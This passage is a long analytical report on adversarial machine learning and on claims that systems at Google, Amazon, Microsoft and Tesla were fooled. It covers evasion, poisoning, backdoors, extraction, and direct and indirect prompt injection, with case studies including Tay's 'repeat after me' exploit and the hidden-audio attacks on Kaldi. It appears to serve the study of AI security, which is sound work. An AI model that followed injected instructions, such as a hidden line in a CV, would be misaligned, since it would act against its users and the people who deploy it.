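# Evidence that machine learning systems at major internet companies have been compromised or misled

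## What does it mean to compromise or mislead a machine learning system?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Large internet companies use it to filter spam, rank search results, recognise objects in photographs and run chatbots. A spammer may attack such a system to get mail delivered, and a competitor may attack an expensive model to copy it cheaply. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. That count doesn't show whether anyone has carried out such attacks against Google, Microsoft or their peers.

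### How a deployed model works

To build a spam filter, for example, engineers start with a large collection of messages, each labelled as spam or legitimate. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm changes the parameters step by step to reduce the "loss", which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Once the filter does well on messages that the engineers held back for testing, the company deploys it. The model then estimates the probability that each new, unlabelled message is spam. If the probability is high, such as 97%, the mail service moves the message to the junk folder.

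A spam filter learns which words, links and senders were associated with the label "spam" in its training data, not a definition of fraud. An attacker may get a fraudulent message past it by avoiding those patterns or by changing which patterns it learns. Some services continue training their filters after launch on new messages and user reports, so attackers can keep trying to change what the filter learns for as long as the service runs.

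A chatbot works in much the same order, with more stages. The developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and then adjusts it using example answers and human ratings. The company that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's message. The product may also fetch documents or web pages and give them to the model with the question. In an agent, the surrounding software passes the model's output to tools such as a browser or an email account, and returns the results to the model for the next step.

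### Where an attacker can reach it

Attackers can first reach a machine learning system through its training data. Developers collect this data from sources that nobody fully controls, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address on the list and put new content there. Inputs are even easier to reach, since the sender of an email, for example, decides what it contains. The query interface lets anyone with an account send the model questions and study the answers. Attackers can also target the ordinary software and accounts around the model, including servers, code libraries, employees' passwords, and the tools that an agent can operate. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists similar routes to a model: the system that houses it, a public interface, or a product that uses it.

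Vassilev and colleagues leave break-ins to the hosting platform out of their taxonomy because older cybersecurity taxonomies already cover them. That is sensible for a vocabulary of new techniques, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether a company's machine learning system has been compromised, since a thief who copies a model file with a stolen password still obtains the model.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as is usual for an outsider attacking a commercial service. Black-box attacks can still be practical. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under a thousand. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop a white-box attack on it,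 and then try the same attack on the real target. This often works, probably because different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer, without changing the model itself. A spammer might write "fr3e m0ney", which a person can read easily but a filter may not recognise. Formally, given a model f and an original input x, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = t, where t is the answer the attacker wants. The size of δ can be measured, for example, by its ordinary geometric length. With images, δ can be too faint for a person to notice.

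In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes how a model will behave by planting data that it will learn from or by tampering with the training process. For example, a shop's rivals could poison a spam filter by reporting the shop's honest newsletters as spam until the filter learns to discard them. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its owner can usually see in routine accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning causes errors in only a few cases that the attacker has chosen. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger that the attacker planted during training, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture.

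Model extraction means copying a model by querying it and using its answers. For example, a firm could copy much of a translation service's ability by sending it millions of sentences and training its own translator on the replies. NIST defines the term more narrowly, as extracting details of a model's architecture and parameters, but broader usage also includes copying its abilities. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a perfect copy is impossible, so an attacker can realistically aim only for a different model that performs about as well. The copy may be valuable in itself, or the attacker may use it as a substitute for the original when preparing an evasion attack.

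Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, as text. An attacker can therefore put instructions where the product's designer expected only material to read. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from a third party, and the victim is often the user. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in white text in a CV, and the employer's AI assistant might follow it and recommend the candidate. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the overriding instructions. A jailbreak is a direct prompt injection that aims to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce.

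### Misleading a model and compromising it

To mislead a model is to get a wrong or unwanted output from it while its software stays intact and runs as its makers wrote it. To compromise a system is to gain access that its owner did not authorise, or to alter it without authority. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, by the law scholar Ryan Calo and his co-authors, examines this difference. It observes that lawmakers built the rules on hacking around breaking into computers, and that techniques for manipulating a model may force them to reconsider what counts as hacking. "You're not doing it by breaking into the system," Calo said in an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Hackers tricked a Tesla, and it's a sign of things to come*.

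The difference matters legally in the United States. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, liability depends on unauthorised access or damage to a computer. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) raises the possibility that attacks on models involve neither. A spammer who writes "fr3e m0ney" to evade a filter, for example, reaches the recipient's inbox by ordinary email, without breaking into any computer.

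Evasion is the clearest example of misleading a system, and theft of a model file is the clearest example of compromising one. Poisoning is harder to classify. People who file false spam reports use a button that the company gave them, and they don't alter any code. But their reports change the model's parameters against the owner's wishes, and the changes remain after the attackers have gone. In that sense a poisoned model is compromised, even if nobody broke into a computer. A description of such a case should state both how the data got in and whether it changed the model's behaviour.

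Prompt injection can mislead a system and can also lead to a compromise. A chatbot that gives a false summary of a web page because of a sentence hidden in it has been misled. If a hidden sentence makes an assistant with access to a mailbox forward private emails to the attacker, the system has also been compromised, because the attacker has obtained data that nobody authorised them to see. Extraction through a public interface fits neither description well, since the owner loses something they meant to keep even though the answers may all be correct and the software untouched.

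### Four grades of evidence

Many published accounts of "attacks" describe experiments rather than real attacks. Conventional cybersecurity distinguishes the two. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* does not count research on a flaw or proof-of-concept code as active exploitation, but it does count a real attacker's attempt, even one that reached only a decoy machine. MITRE makes a similar distinction in ATLAS with the labels Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized. For attacks on particular companies' machine learning systems, four grades are more useful because they also distinguish a company's live service from a copy of it.

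| Grade | What happens | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile incident | Someone seeking gain, harm or mischief attacks a system in real use | Someone exploited a weakness, or tried to |
| Outside test | Researchers or journalists attack a company's live service to show that the attack works | The live service, with its defences in place, gave way at that time |
| Red-team exercise | A company or its contractor attacks the company's own system to find weaknesses | The system had the weakness under the conditions of the exercise |
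| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers attack a copy of a company's system, or a stand-in for it, and never the live service | A kind of model has the weakness |

Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017) describes a laboratory demonstration in which researchers altered road signs so that an image classifier misread them. This showed a weakness in that kind of classifier but did not establish whether any car on sale would have made the same mistake. Retellings easily lose this distinction. In the introduction to their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe well-known cases in which altered images caused cars to swerve into the opposite lane and stop signs to be misread as speed limit signs, which a reader could take for accidents on public roads. The taxonomy later treats the sign attack as a research method and notes that many evasion attacks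 exist only in research settings.

Unlike a laboratory copy, a company's live service may run several models together, limit the number of queries, or send doubtful cases to human reviewers. An outside test of the live service has to get past all of these safeguards, so it is much better evidence about the company than a demonstration on a copy. A single attack can involve both a copy and the live service. For example, researchers trained an imitation of the email filter of Proofpoint, a security firm, and used what they learned from it to evade the real one. Vassilev and colleagues still class this as a demonstration by researchers that led to no attack "in the wild".

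Red-team exercises have a different limitation. The testers may work with defences switched off or with access that outsiders don't have, so finding a weakness doesn't show that an outsider could have found it. The company also decides what to publish, though the weaknesses it does publish are credible because it has little reason to invent them.

Evidence of a hostile incident may not show that the system was fooled. In the second half of 2020 ID.me, a service that US states used to check the identity of people claiming benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. That figure shows hostile intent on a large scale, but not how many attempts succeeded. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey did get fake driving licences past the same service, wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million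 fraud. The grades describe the kind of event, not how well it is documented, so a carefully recorded outside test can deserve more confidence than a hostile incident known only from a single anonymous remark.

### Failure without an attacker

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos, which Google had launched the month before. The software had automatically sorted them into categories. It had labelled his brother's graduation correctly, as WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) recounts, but had put pictures of Alciné and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". About two hours after he posted a screenshot, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, the Google engineer Yonatan Zunger asked for permission to examine his account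 data to find out how it had happened, and Google apologised.

This was a serious failure of a machine learning system at a major internet company, but it was not an attack. The photographs were Alciné's own, he used the app as Google intended, and nobody was trying to cause the result. Vassilev and colleagues draw the same boundary, excluding flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The harm to the people in the picture is the same either way, but the distinction affects the remedy, because a company responds to an attack with defences against attackers and to an error like this one with better data and testing.

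The case also shows why a count of AI incidents is a bad measure of attacks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists the episode as *Incident 16* and describes the labelling as a mistake. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database includes any alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system. An incident can therefore qualify without an attacker.

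A crime committed with the help of AI is not always an attack on the AI. A fraudster who has a chatbot write his phishing emails is attacking the people who receive them, and he has attacked the chatbot too only if he had to get around its restrictions.

### Which companies count

This report counts Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as major internet companies, along with AI developers that now run services on a similar scale, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Tesla is a carmaker, but the report includes it for two reasons. A 2020 claim listed it with Google, Amazon and Microsoft as a company whose systems attackers had fooled. And in March 2019, researchers at Tencent got a Model S to switch lanes by placing stickers on the road, as PortSwigger's *Adversarial attacks against machine learning systems* describes.

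## What does the claim that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla were fooled rest on?

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE published the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, a chart of techniques for attacking machine learning systems, which MITRE later developed into ATLAS. They wrote it for corporate security analysts. The first reason they gave in the introduction for analysts to care was that in the previous three years Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla "have had their ML systems tricked, evaded, or misled".

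Each company's name in that sentence links to a news article. ZDNet wrote about Google's image recognition, Fast Company about Amazon's Alexa and birdsong, the Guardian about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and IEEE Spectrum about stickers and Tesla's Autopilot. Only the Guardian's story is about a hostile incident, and it dates from March 2016, well outside the three years. The other three articles report research. Researchers tested a published model in Google's case, an open-source speech recogniser in Amazon's, and a real car in Tesla's.

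### Google: a downloaded model and a tilted fire truck

ZDNet's article probably describes *Strike (with) a Pose*, a 2018 study by Alcorn, Li and colleagues. The Gurney Journey blog post *How to fool Google's image-recognition algorithm* (2020) quotes a ZDNet passage about a fire truck that a neural network recognises from the front but mistakes for a school bus, a fireboat or a bobsled when the truck is turned. The study has the same fire truck and the same kinds of mistake. *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, a summary from Adobe Research, one co-author's employer, also mentions the bobsled.

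The study tested Inception-v3, an image classifier that Google had designed and released. The researchers took a trained copy from the PyTorch model zoo, a public collection of models. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 things that a driver might meet, such as school buses and traffic lights, and rendered them as pictures with graphics software. The classifier named the objects correctly in 83% of ordinary views, slightly better than its 77% on a standard set of photographs, so the artificial pictures were not themselves the problem.

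Then they moved and rotated each object at random. For the median object, the classifier gave the right answer for only 3.09% of the positions. A turn of about eight degrees could cause a mistake.

The researchers also searched for positions that would produce a particular wrong answer. Let w stand for the object's position and rotation, R(w) for the resulting picture, and f_t for the probability that the classifier assigns to a wrong label t. The search looks for

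w* = arg max f_t(R(w)),

the pose that makes the wrong label as likely as possible. Unlike a faintly altered image, the result is a normal view of a normal object that happens to lie at an odd angle.

This was a laboratory demonstration, and Alcorn and colleagues never sent a picture to Google Photos or any other Google service. The weakness was not unique to Google's model. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50, two other well-known classifiers trained on the same photographs. "Attack" is probably the wrong word, since the model can make these errors without anyone intending it to. The researchers found real photographs online of vehicles in poses that it misclassified, such as an overturned bus.

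Better evidence about Google existed. In December 2017, within the three years, MIT students got Google's commercial Cloud Vision service to label a picture of four machine guns as probably a helicopter, without access to the service's code, as Morris (2017) reported in Fortune. A link to this outside test would have supported the sentence.

Press reports at the time often failed to distinguish the company's models from its services. A month earlier, *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle* (Vanian, 2017) had described how an MIT team fooled "Google's software" with a 3D-printed turtle. According to a later press report quoted on Slashdot, InceptionV3 was the model that took the turtle for a rifle, and only the subsequent work reached Cloud Vision.

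### Amazon: birdsong and a recogniser called Kaldi

The research behind the Fast Company article came from Ruhr-Universität Bochum in Germany, according to Mental Floss' *Messages Hidden in Bird Calls or Music Could Be Used to Hijack*, which retold the article. In that study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that turns speech into text.

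Kaldi breaks a recording into short frames and measures the frequencies in each. A neural network then estimates which speech sounds the frames contain, and a decoder searches for the most likely sequence of words. In a white-box attack, the researchers chose a recording and the sentence they wanted Kaldi to output. They measured how far Kaldi's output was from that sentence, traced the error back through the network to the sound wave, changed the wave slightly, and repeated this hundreds of times.

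To keep the changes hard to hear, the attack relied on an effect that MP3 compression also uses, in which a loud tone masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. The method also calculated which moments in the recording best suited the sounds of the hidden sentence. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

The researchers scored the attack by its word error rate, (D + I + S)/N, where D, I and S are the numbers of deleted, inserted and substituted words and N is the number of words in the sentence. A low rate means Kaldi's transcript closely matched the attackers' intended sentence. With no limits on audible noise, the rate was 1.43%. Imposing limits raised it to 64.29%, and better timing brought it down to 36.43%. When the researchers relaxed the limits and allowed more rounds of adjustment, they hid the complete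 sentence in up to 98% of cases. None of the 22 people in a listening test could make out the hidden words, and they understood the original speech as well as before.

The claim about Alexa is only an inference. The team partly reverse-engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa, and found signs that it used Kaldi internally. They did not report playing any of their recordings to an Echo. Instead, they fed audio files directly into their own copy of Kaldi, which they had trained on readings from the Wall Street Journal, and assumed that nothing would distort the sound on the way. Thorsten Holz, one of the researchers, said in a 2018 university press release, *Secret messages for Alexa and Co*, "Our attack does not yet work via the air interface." The team wrote that a similar attack on Alexa "can also be imagined", though the details of Amazon's system were hard to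 obtain.

This too was a laboratory demonstration, on a stand-in rather than on Amazon's own model. The university became less cautious about linking Kaldi to Alexa. In 2018, Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security's *Secret messages for Alexa and Co* described Kaldi as "believed to be contained in" Alexa. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019) stated that Kaldi "is integrated in" Alexa. The 2019 release did report real progress, since the hidden commands now worked through loudspeakers. But the earlier attacks it mentioned were on Kaldi, and an over-the-air attack still has to succeed on Amazon's version of the software to show that Alexa was fooled.

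### Microsoft and Tesla: real products

Tay, by contrast, was a live product that users attacked. Microsoft had put the chatbot on Twitter, where users deliberately got it to say racist things. Microsoft co-published the matrix and knew about the incident first-hand. But the three years before October 2020 began in October 2017, when Tay had already been offline for a year and a half.

The Tesla article is based on Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), as The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* shows. Keen Lab, the security research team of the Chinese internet company Tencent, worked on a Model S and reported three results, which are evidence of different things.

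Autopilot finds its lane by recognising road markings. In the test that made the headlines, the researchers put stickers on the ground that Autopilot misread as markings, and the car moved into the oncoming lane. The Register (2019) described the stickers as three small squares. In another test, the researchers used a specially made image to make the car falsely detect rain and turn on its wipers. According to Tesla, they showed the image on a television placed directly in front of the windscreen.

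For the third result, the researchers broke into the Autopilot software and then steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when the driver hadn't switched Autopilot on. This different kind of attack compromised the car's computers and didn't require fooling a model. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before Keen Lab reported the work.

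The lane and wiper tests count as outside tests because the researchers attacked a system that Tesla sold to the public, although they used a car under their own control. Tesla dismissed the lane attack as "not a real-world concern", arguing that a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. That is a reasonable point about the danger, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the software misread the road. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, didn't dispute the finding. He wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual," according to the South China Morning Post, which also noted that Tencent owned shares in Tesla. Tesla told the researchers that their report didn't qualify for a bug bounty payment but that it looked forward to more from them, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*.

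Tesla also said it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the research. Tesla has an interest in saying so and may not notice every case, but nothing in Keen Lab's account suggests that anyone outside the lab had used these methods.

Taken literally, the claim is true of Tesla within the stated period. It is true of Microsoft if the period is extended, and of Google if a different source is cited. The birdsong study does not support it for Amazon.

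### The authors' own case

Besides relying on news stories, Microsoft and MITRE wrote that they had filled the matrix with techniques they had "vetted to be effective against production ML systems", meaning systems in actual use. In announcing the matrix, Microsoft also reported "a notable increase in attacks on commercial ML systems" over the previous four years. The company said it had learned that attackers steal models partly to evade them later, and that they combine the new techniques with old ones such as phishing. It also pointed out that CVE, the public register of software flaws, listed a machine learning component of a commercial product for the first time in 2020.

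These statements deserve some weight because Microsoft runs large machine learning systems and has teams that test and defend them, so its staff will have seen attacks that outsiders have not. But in the announcement, Microsoft did not say how many attacks there were, what the increase was measured against or who the attackers were. The claim about vetting also does not show that criminals have used these techniques. A technique that works against a production system in a red-team exercise is a realistic threat even if no criminal has used it, and a flaw can be listed in CVE without any criminal having exploited it.

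The famous sentence can also be defended on its wording, since "tricked, evaded, or misled" doesn't specify who did the tricking. Whether a researcher or a thief exposed a weakness may hardly matter to an engineer deciding what to protect. But the distinction matters a good deal to someone who wants to know how often attacks happen, and the sentence appears in a passage about a rising trend in attacks.

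### A forecast and a survey

That passage continues with a forecast from Gartner, a market research firm. On the project page, Microsoft and MITRE write that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model). But Gartner's own sentence from October 2019, quoted in Microsoft's announcement, refers to 30% of "all AI cyberattacks".

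The missing word greatly changes the number of attacks predicted. If companies suffered a million cyberattacks in a year, a thousand of them AI cyberattacks, the project page's version would mean 300,000 attacks by these methods, and Gartner's would mean 300. Gartner's version also implies that most AI cyberattacks would use some other method. Both versions are predictions, so neither is evidence that attacks had taken place.

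The third reason on the project page was that industry was unprepared. Microsoft and MITRE cited a survey for this, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). All its authors worked at Microsoft, and the first, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, is also listed first among the matrix's contributors. They interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though at some organisations one person held both roles.

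According to the project page, 25 of the 28 organisations "did not know how to secure their ML systems". According to the paper's introduction and Microsoft's announcement, the same 25 lacked "the right tools". A company can know how to secure its systems and still lack the tools to do it. The project page's wording has some basis, since the paper reports that only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, but it uses the figure for missing tools to support a claim about missing knowledge.

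Even the 25 is uncertain. In the detailed findings, Kumar and colleagues report that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools, and that three others, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The introduction's figure of 25 may include those three. The paper has other small slips. The breakdown by sector adds up to 29 organisations, and so do the votes for the most worrying attack, although each organisation could choose only one. None of this alters the main finding, since 22 out of 25 is also a large majority.

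The survey's sample is hard to generalise from. Cybersecurity firms made up more than a third of it, most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe, and the researchers included no start-ups. They acknowledge these limits. Security firms may be better prepared than most organisations, in which case the survey would understate the problem, but it is too small to show whether this is so.

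More importantly, the findings describe how prepared and how worried organisations were, not how many had been attacked. One security analyst told the interviewers that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, which the researchers suggest may be because of Tay's fame. Two named ordinary adversarial examples, and none named adversarial examples in the physical world. Yet the Google, Amazon and Tesla articles are about one or the other of these two kinds of evasion.

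The sentence about the four companies also appears to have originated in this paper. Kumar and colleagues wrote that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had "faced some degree of adversarial attacks" in the previous three years. Their sources were partly different from those cited later and somewhat closer to the research. They cited the turtle study for Google, a 2019 paper on using music to interfere with wake-word detection for Amazon, Microsoft's own statement about Tay, and the Keen Lab report for Tesla. By October the phrase had become "tricked, evaded, or misled", and the references for all four companies were news articles.

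### How demonstrations became incidents

News coverage moved the sentence further from its sources. Help Net Security's *A new threat matrix outlines attacks against machine learning systems* repeated the words about the four companies as something that MITRE "notes", directly after Microsoft's statement that attacks were on the uptick, so readers would naturally take the companies as examples of the uptick. The claim now had two well-known organisations behind it, and few people were likely to follow the links far enough to find that they led to a rendered image of a fire truck.

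The Alexa story spread in a similar way. Mental Floss was careful to write that hackers "could theoretically" hide commands in sounds. Government Technology turned the story into a quiz question, *Amazon's Alexa can be hacked using the sound of what?*, with the answer "the sound of birds chirping". The explanation below the answer uses the word "theoretically" about attacks through television or radio, but it also describes the devices' microphones picking up the manipulated sound, whereas the 2018 experiment involved no microphone.

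The AI Incident Database has a copy of Keen Lab's announcement among its reports, which includes Tesla's statement that no customer had been harmed. The database's broad rules may allow this, but the entry describes a research project.

Academic writers also blur the line between researchers' demonstrations and real-world attacks, though their readers are better placed to notice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a review of recent work, has a section called "Notable Attack Incidents". Its six entries cover fraudulent card payments, a chatbot, road signs (twice), spam filters, and voice assistants such as Alexa and Google Assistant. The heading suggests real-world attacks, but researchers carried out all six to show that they were possible. Wang and colleagues say so in each entry, and add that such attacks have not yet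 caused widespread financial loss, so a careful reader won't be misled.

Elsewhere in the same survey, the wording is less clear. Wang and colleagues write that "in one recent incident" an autonomous car failed to identify a trolleybus and road signs when a laser beam hit its camera. One of the two works they cite for this is a study they had used a page earlier as an example of a laser attack on traffic-sign recognition.

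## Which hostile attacks on filters, search rankings and early chatbots are documented?

The attack on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users provoked into racist posts, is probably the most famous hostile incident involving a large company's machine learning system. Nobody disputes that the users did it on purpose, but how they did it is much less certain. The attack is usually described as data poisoning, which may be wrong.

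### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Tay chatted with people on Twitter and two messaging apps in the style of an American teenager. Engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Microsoft told the public that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it.

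A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together Tay's first day from tweets and from posts on /pol/, a 4chan board whose users enjoy provoking people. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours users baited the bot more or less at random, which produced some laughs but, in the blogger's view, didn't change how it behaved. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever he wrote after "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/. Tay signed off just after midnight, and Microsoft suspended the account. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times in about 16 hours, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

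Microsoft's first statement, which Ingram (2016) quoted in Fortune on 24 March, was mild: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The next day Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He took responsibility for not foreseeing it, but PCWorld noted that he didn't explain how the attack worked.

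The *Case Studies Page* that accompanied Microsoft and MITRE's threat matrix lists the incident as "Tay Poisoning". According to its summary, Tay used its conversations as training data, users worked together to exploit this, and the poisoned data led Tay to produce more offensive material. The summary's two sources are Lee's post, which didn't describe a mechanism, and the IEEE Spectrum article, which did. According to the article, users exploited the "repeat after me" function, and Tay also absorbed some of what they taught it and later repeated it unprompted. In the article's example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism".

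Proof of poisoning would require text that hostile users had fed to Tay and that Tay later used with other people. Those who searched for such text at the time found little. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reviewed Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat, although some odd ones, including the Gervais reply, were unprompted. The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space first wrote that the repeated text had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced later, but withdrew the claim in an update after looking for examples and finding none.

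Stephen Merity, a machine learning researcher, suspected that the fault lay in the data Microsoft had collected before launching Tay. In *TayAndYou*, he compared Tay's replies with older tweets and found that most of the replies attracting attention, witty or offensive, were almost exact repeats. One matched a tweet from a month earlier, before Tay's public release. He thought it entirely possible that Tay did not learn from its conversations at all.

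The Gervais reply doesn't settle the question. A language model whose original training data included "Hitler", "totalitarianism" and "atheism" near one another could produce that sentence without input from 4chan. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, which argues that attackers exploited a back door in Tay and never changed its views, notes that reporters had found few such examples among nearly 100,000 tweets.

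The case against poisoning also has weaknesses. None of these writers could see Tay's code or logs, and Microsoft was deleting tweets while they searched. Many of the surviving screenshots came from people who had provoked the bot, and a screenshot can easily leave out the message before the reply. Microsoft's phrase "as it learns" also suggests some learning after launch, though a spokesman might say that about any machine learning product.

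In the documented hostile incident, users typed an instruction and Microsoft's bot obeyed it. This is closer to direct prompt injection than to poisoning, because it requires no change to the model. Whether users also changed the model depends on when and how Microsoft retrained it, which the company did not explain.

### Gmail

Better evidence of attempted poisoning comes from Google, whose Gmail spam filter learns partly from users marking messages as spam or legitimate. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

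Suppose that 1,000 messages link to a certain website and 990 of them are labeled "spam". A simple filter that relies on these labels would give a new message with the link a 99% chance of being spam. If the spammers use accounts they control to relabel 600 of the 990 as legitimate, the estimate drops to 390/1,000, or 39%, and the filter may deliver their next batch. Bursztein calls this attack model skewing, because it moves the boundary the model has learned between good and bad messages.

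Bursztein first recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. If a limit let the spammers in the example change only 30 labels, the estimate would still be 96%. The spammers could get around the limit with more accounts, and Bursztein notes that criminals buy and sell accounts for such purposes. He also recommends comparing each newly trained filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and refusing to launch any filter that fails on a fixed set of known attacks and ordinary messages.

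Bursztein is a first-hand source, and he gives dates and a number, which companies rarely do. He makes clear that the spammers aimed to change what a working model learned. But he calls the four episodes "attempts", and he doesn't say who the spammers were, how many false reports they filed, or whether more spam reached inboxes. Google may have filtered out every false report before training. Outsiders can't check his count of four, because only Google had the data.

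The same post describes an evasion attack from some years earlier. A spammer had noticed that when an email contained several versions of the same part, Gmail displayed only the last, so he filled a hidden version with the names of reputable websites for the filter to process. Bursztein also described a 2017 campaign in which 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. He doesn't report whether either attack succeeded, or for how long. All three methods need some patience and a supply of accounts or emails but no knowledge of a model's parameters, which fits the argument that attackers prefer simple methods.

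Attackers may also poison a filter to make it block too much. In a case from the security firm McAfee, someone flooded a virus-sharing site with altered ransomware samples, and several security vendors began to classify the files as ransomware even though most wouldn't run.

### Bing and the planted search results

In 2011 Google published evidence that planted data had changed the results of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, but Google's own engineers had planted the data. Neither company otherwise published evidence that planted data had changed what a model did.

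Google had become suspicious in May 2010, when it noticed that Bing was unusually good at handling rare misspellings, according to Search Engine Land's *Google*. When someone searched Google for "torsoraphy", Google corrected the word to "tarsorrhaphy", an eye operation, and put the Wikipedia article about it first. Bing didn't correct the spelling but put the same article first. In October, Google also saw that the two engines' top ten results were overlapping markedly more often.

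Google's engineers then invented about 100 queries that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and wrote code to put an unrelated page at the top of Google's results for each one. About 20 engineers took laptops home and ran the queries in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. They had switched on Suggested Sites and the Bing toolbar, two features that could send browsing data to Microsoft. They started clicking on the planted results on 17 December, and by 31 December some of the planted pages had appeared in Bing for the same queries. This happened for seven to nine of the 100 queries, depending on when Google checked. Danny Sullivan, who wrote the article, saw the matching results himself before publishing.

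Microsoft replied angrily in *Setting the record straight*, in which Yusuf Mehdi, a senior vice president, denied that Bing copied its competitors' results. He confirmed that Bing used anonymous data on what consenting users clicked as one of more than a thousand inputs to its ranking. He called Google's experiment a "honeypot" attack and compared it to click fraud, which spammers use to produce bogus search results.

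The two companies agreed that Google's engineers had clicked on planted pages, that Microsoft collected clicks, and that the pages rose in Bing. They disagreed about whether this was copying. At a public event, Matt Cutts of Google compared the planted pages to a fake street that a mapmaker invents to find out whether rivals are copying the map, as eWeek's *Microsoft* reported. Nothing on the pages or elsewhere on the web connected them with the made-up queries, so the connection could only have come from Google's results. Harry Shum of Microsoft replied that Bing was learning from its customers, who had agreed to share their data.

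If Google's interpretation is correct, Google was the victim of something close to model extraction, since a competitor was improving its own ranking by collecting the results Google showed users. Google's engineers also did more or less what Mehdi accused them of, feeding false clicks into Bing's live ranking system and causing irrelevant pages to rise to the top. The same experiment can show both because Bing picked up Google's results through the toolbar, which anyone who had it could also use to send Bing misleading data.

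The choice of queries matters a great deal here. Suppose, to simplify, that a search engine scores each page p for a query q by adding up weighted signals:

score(q, p) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

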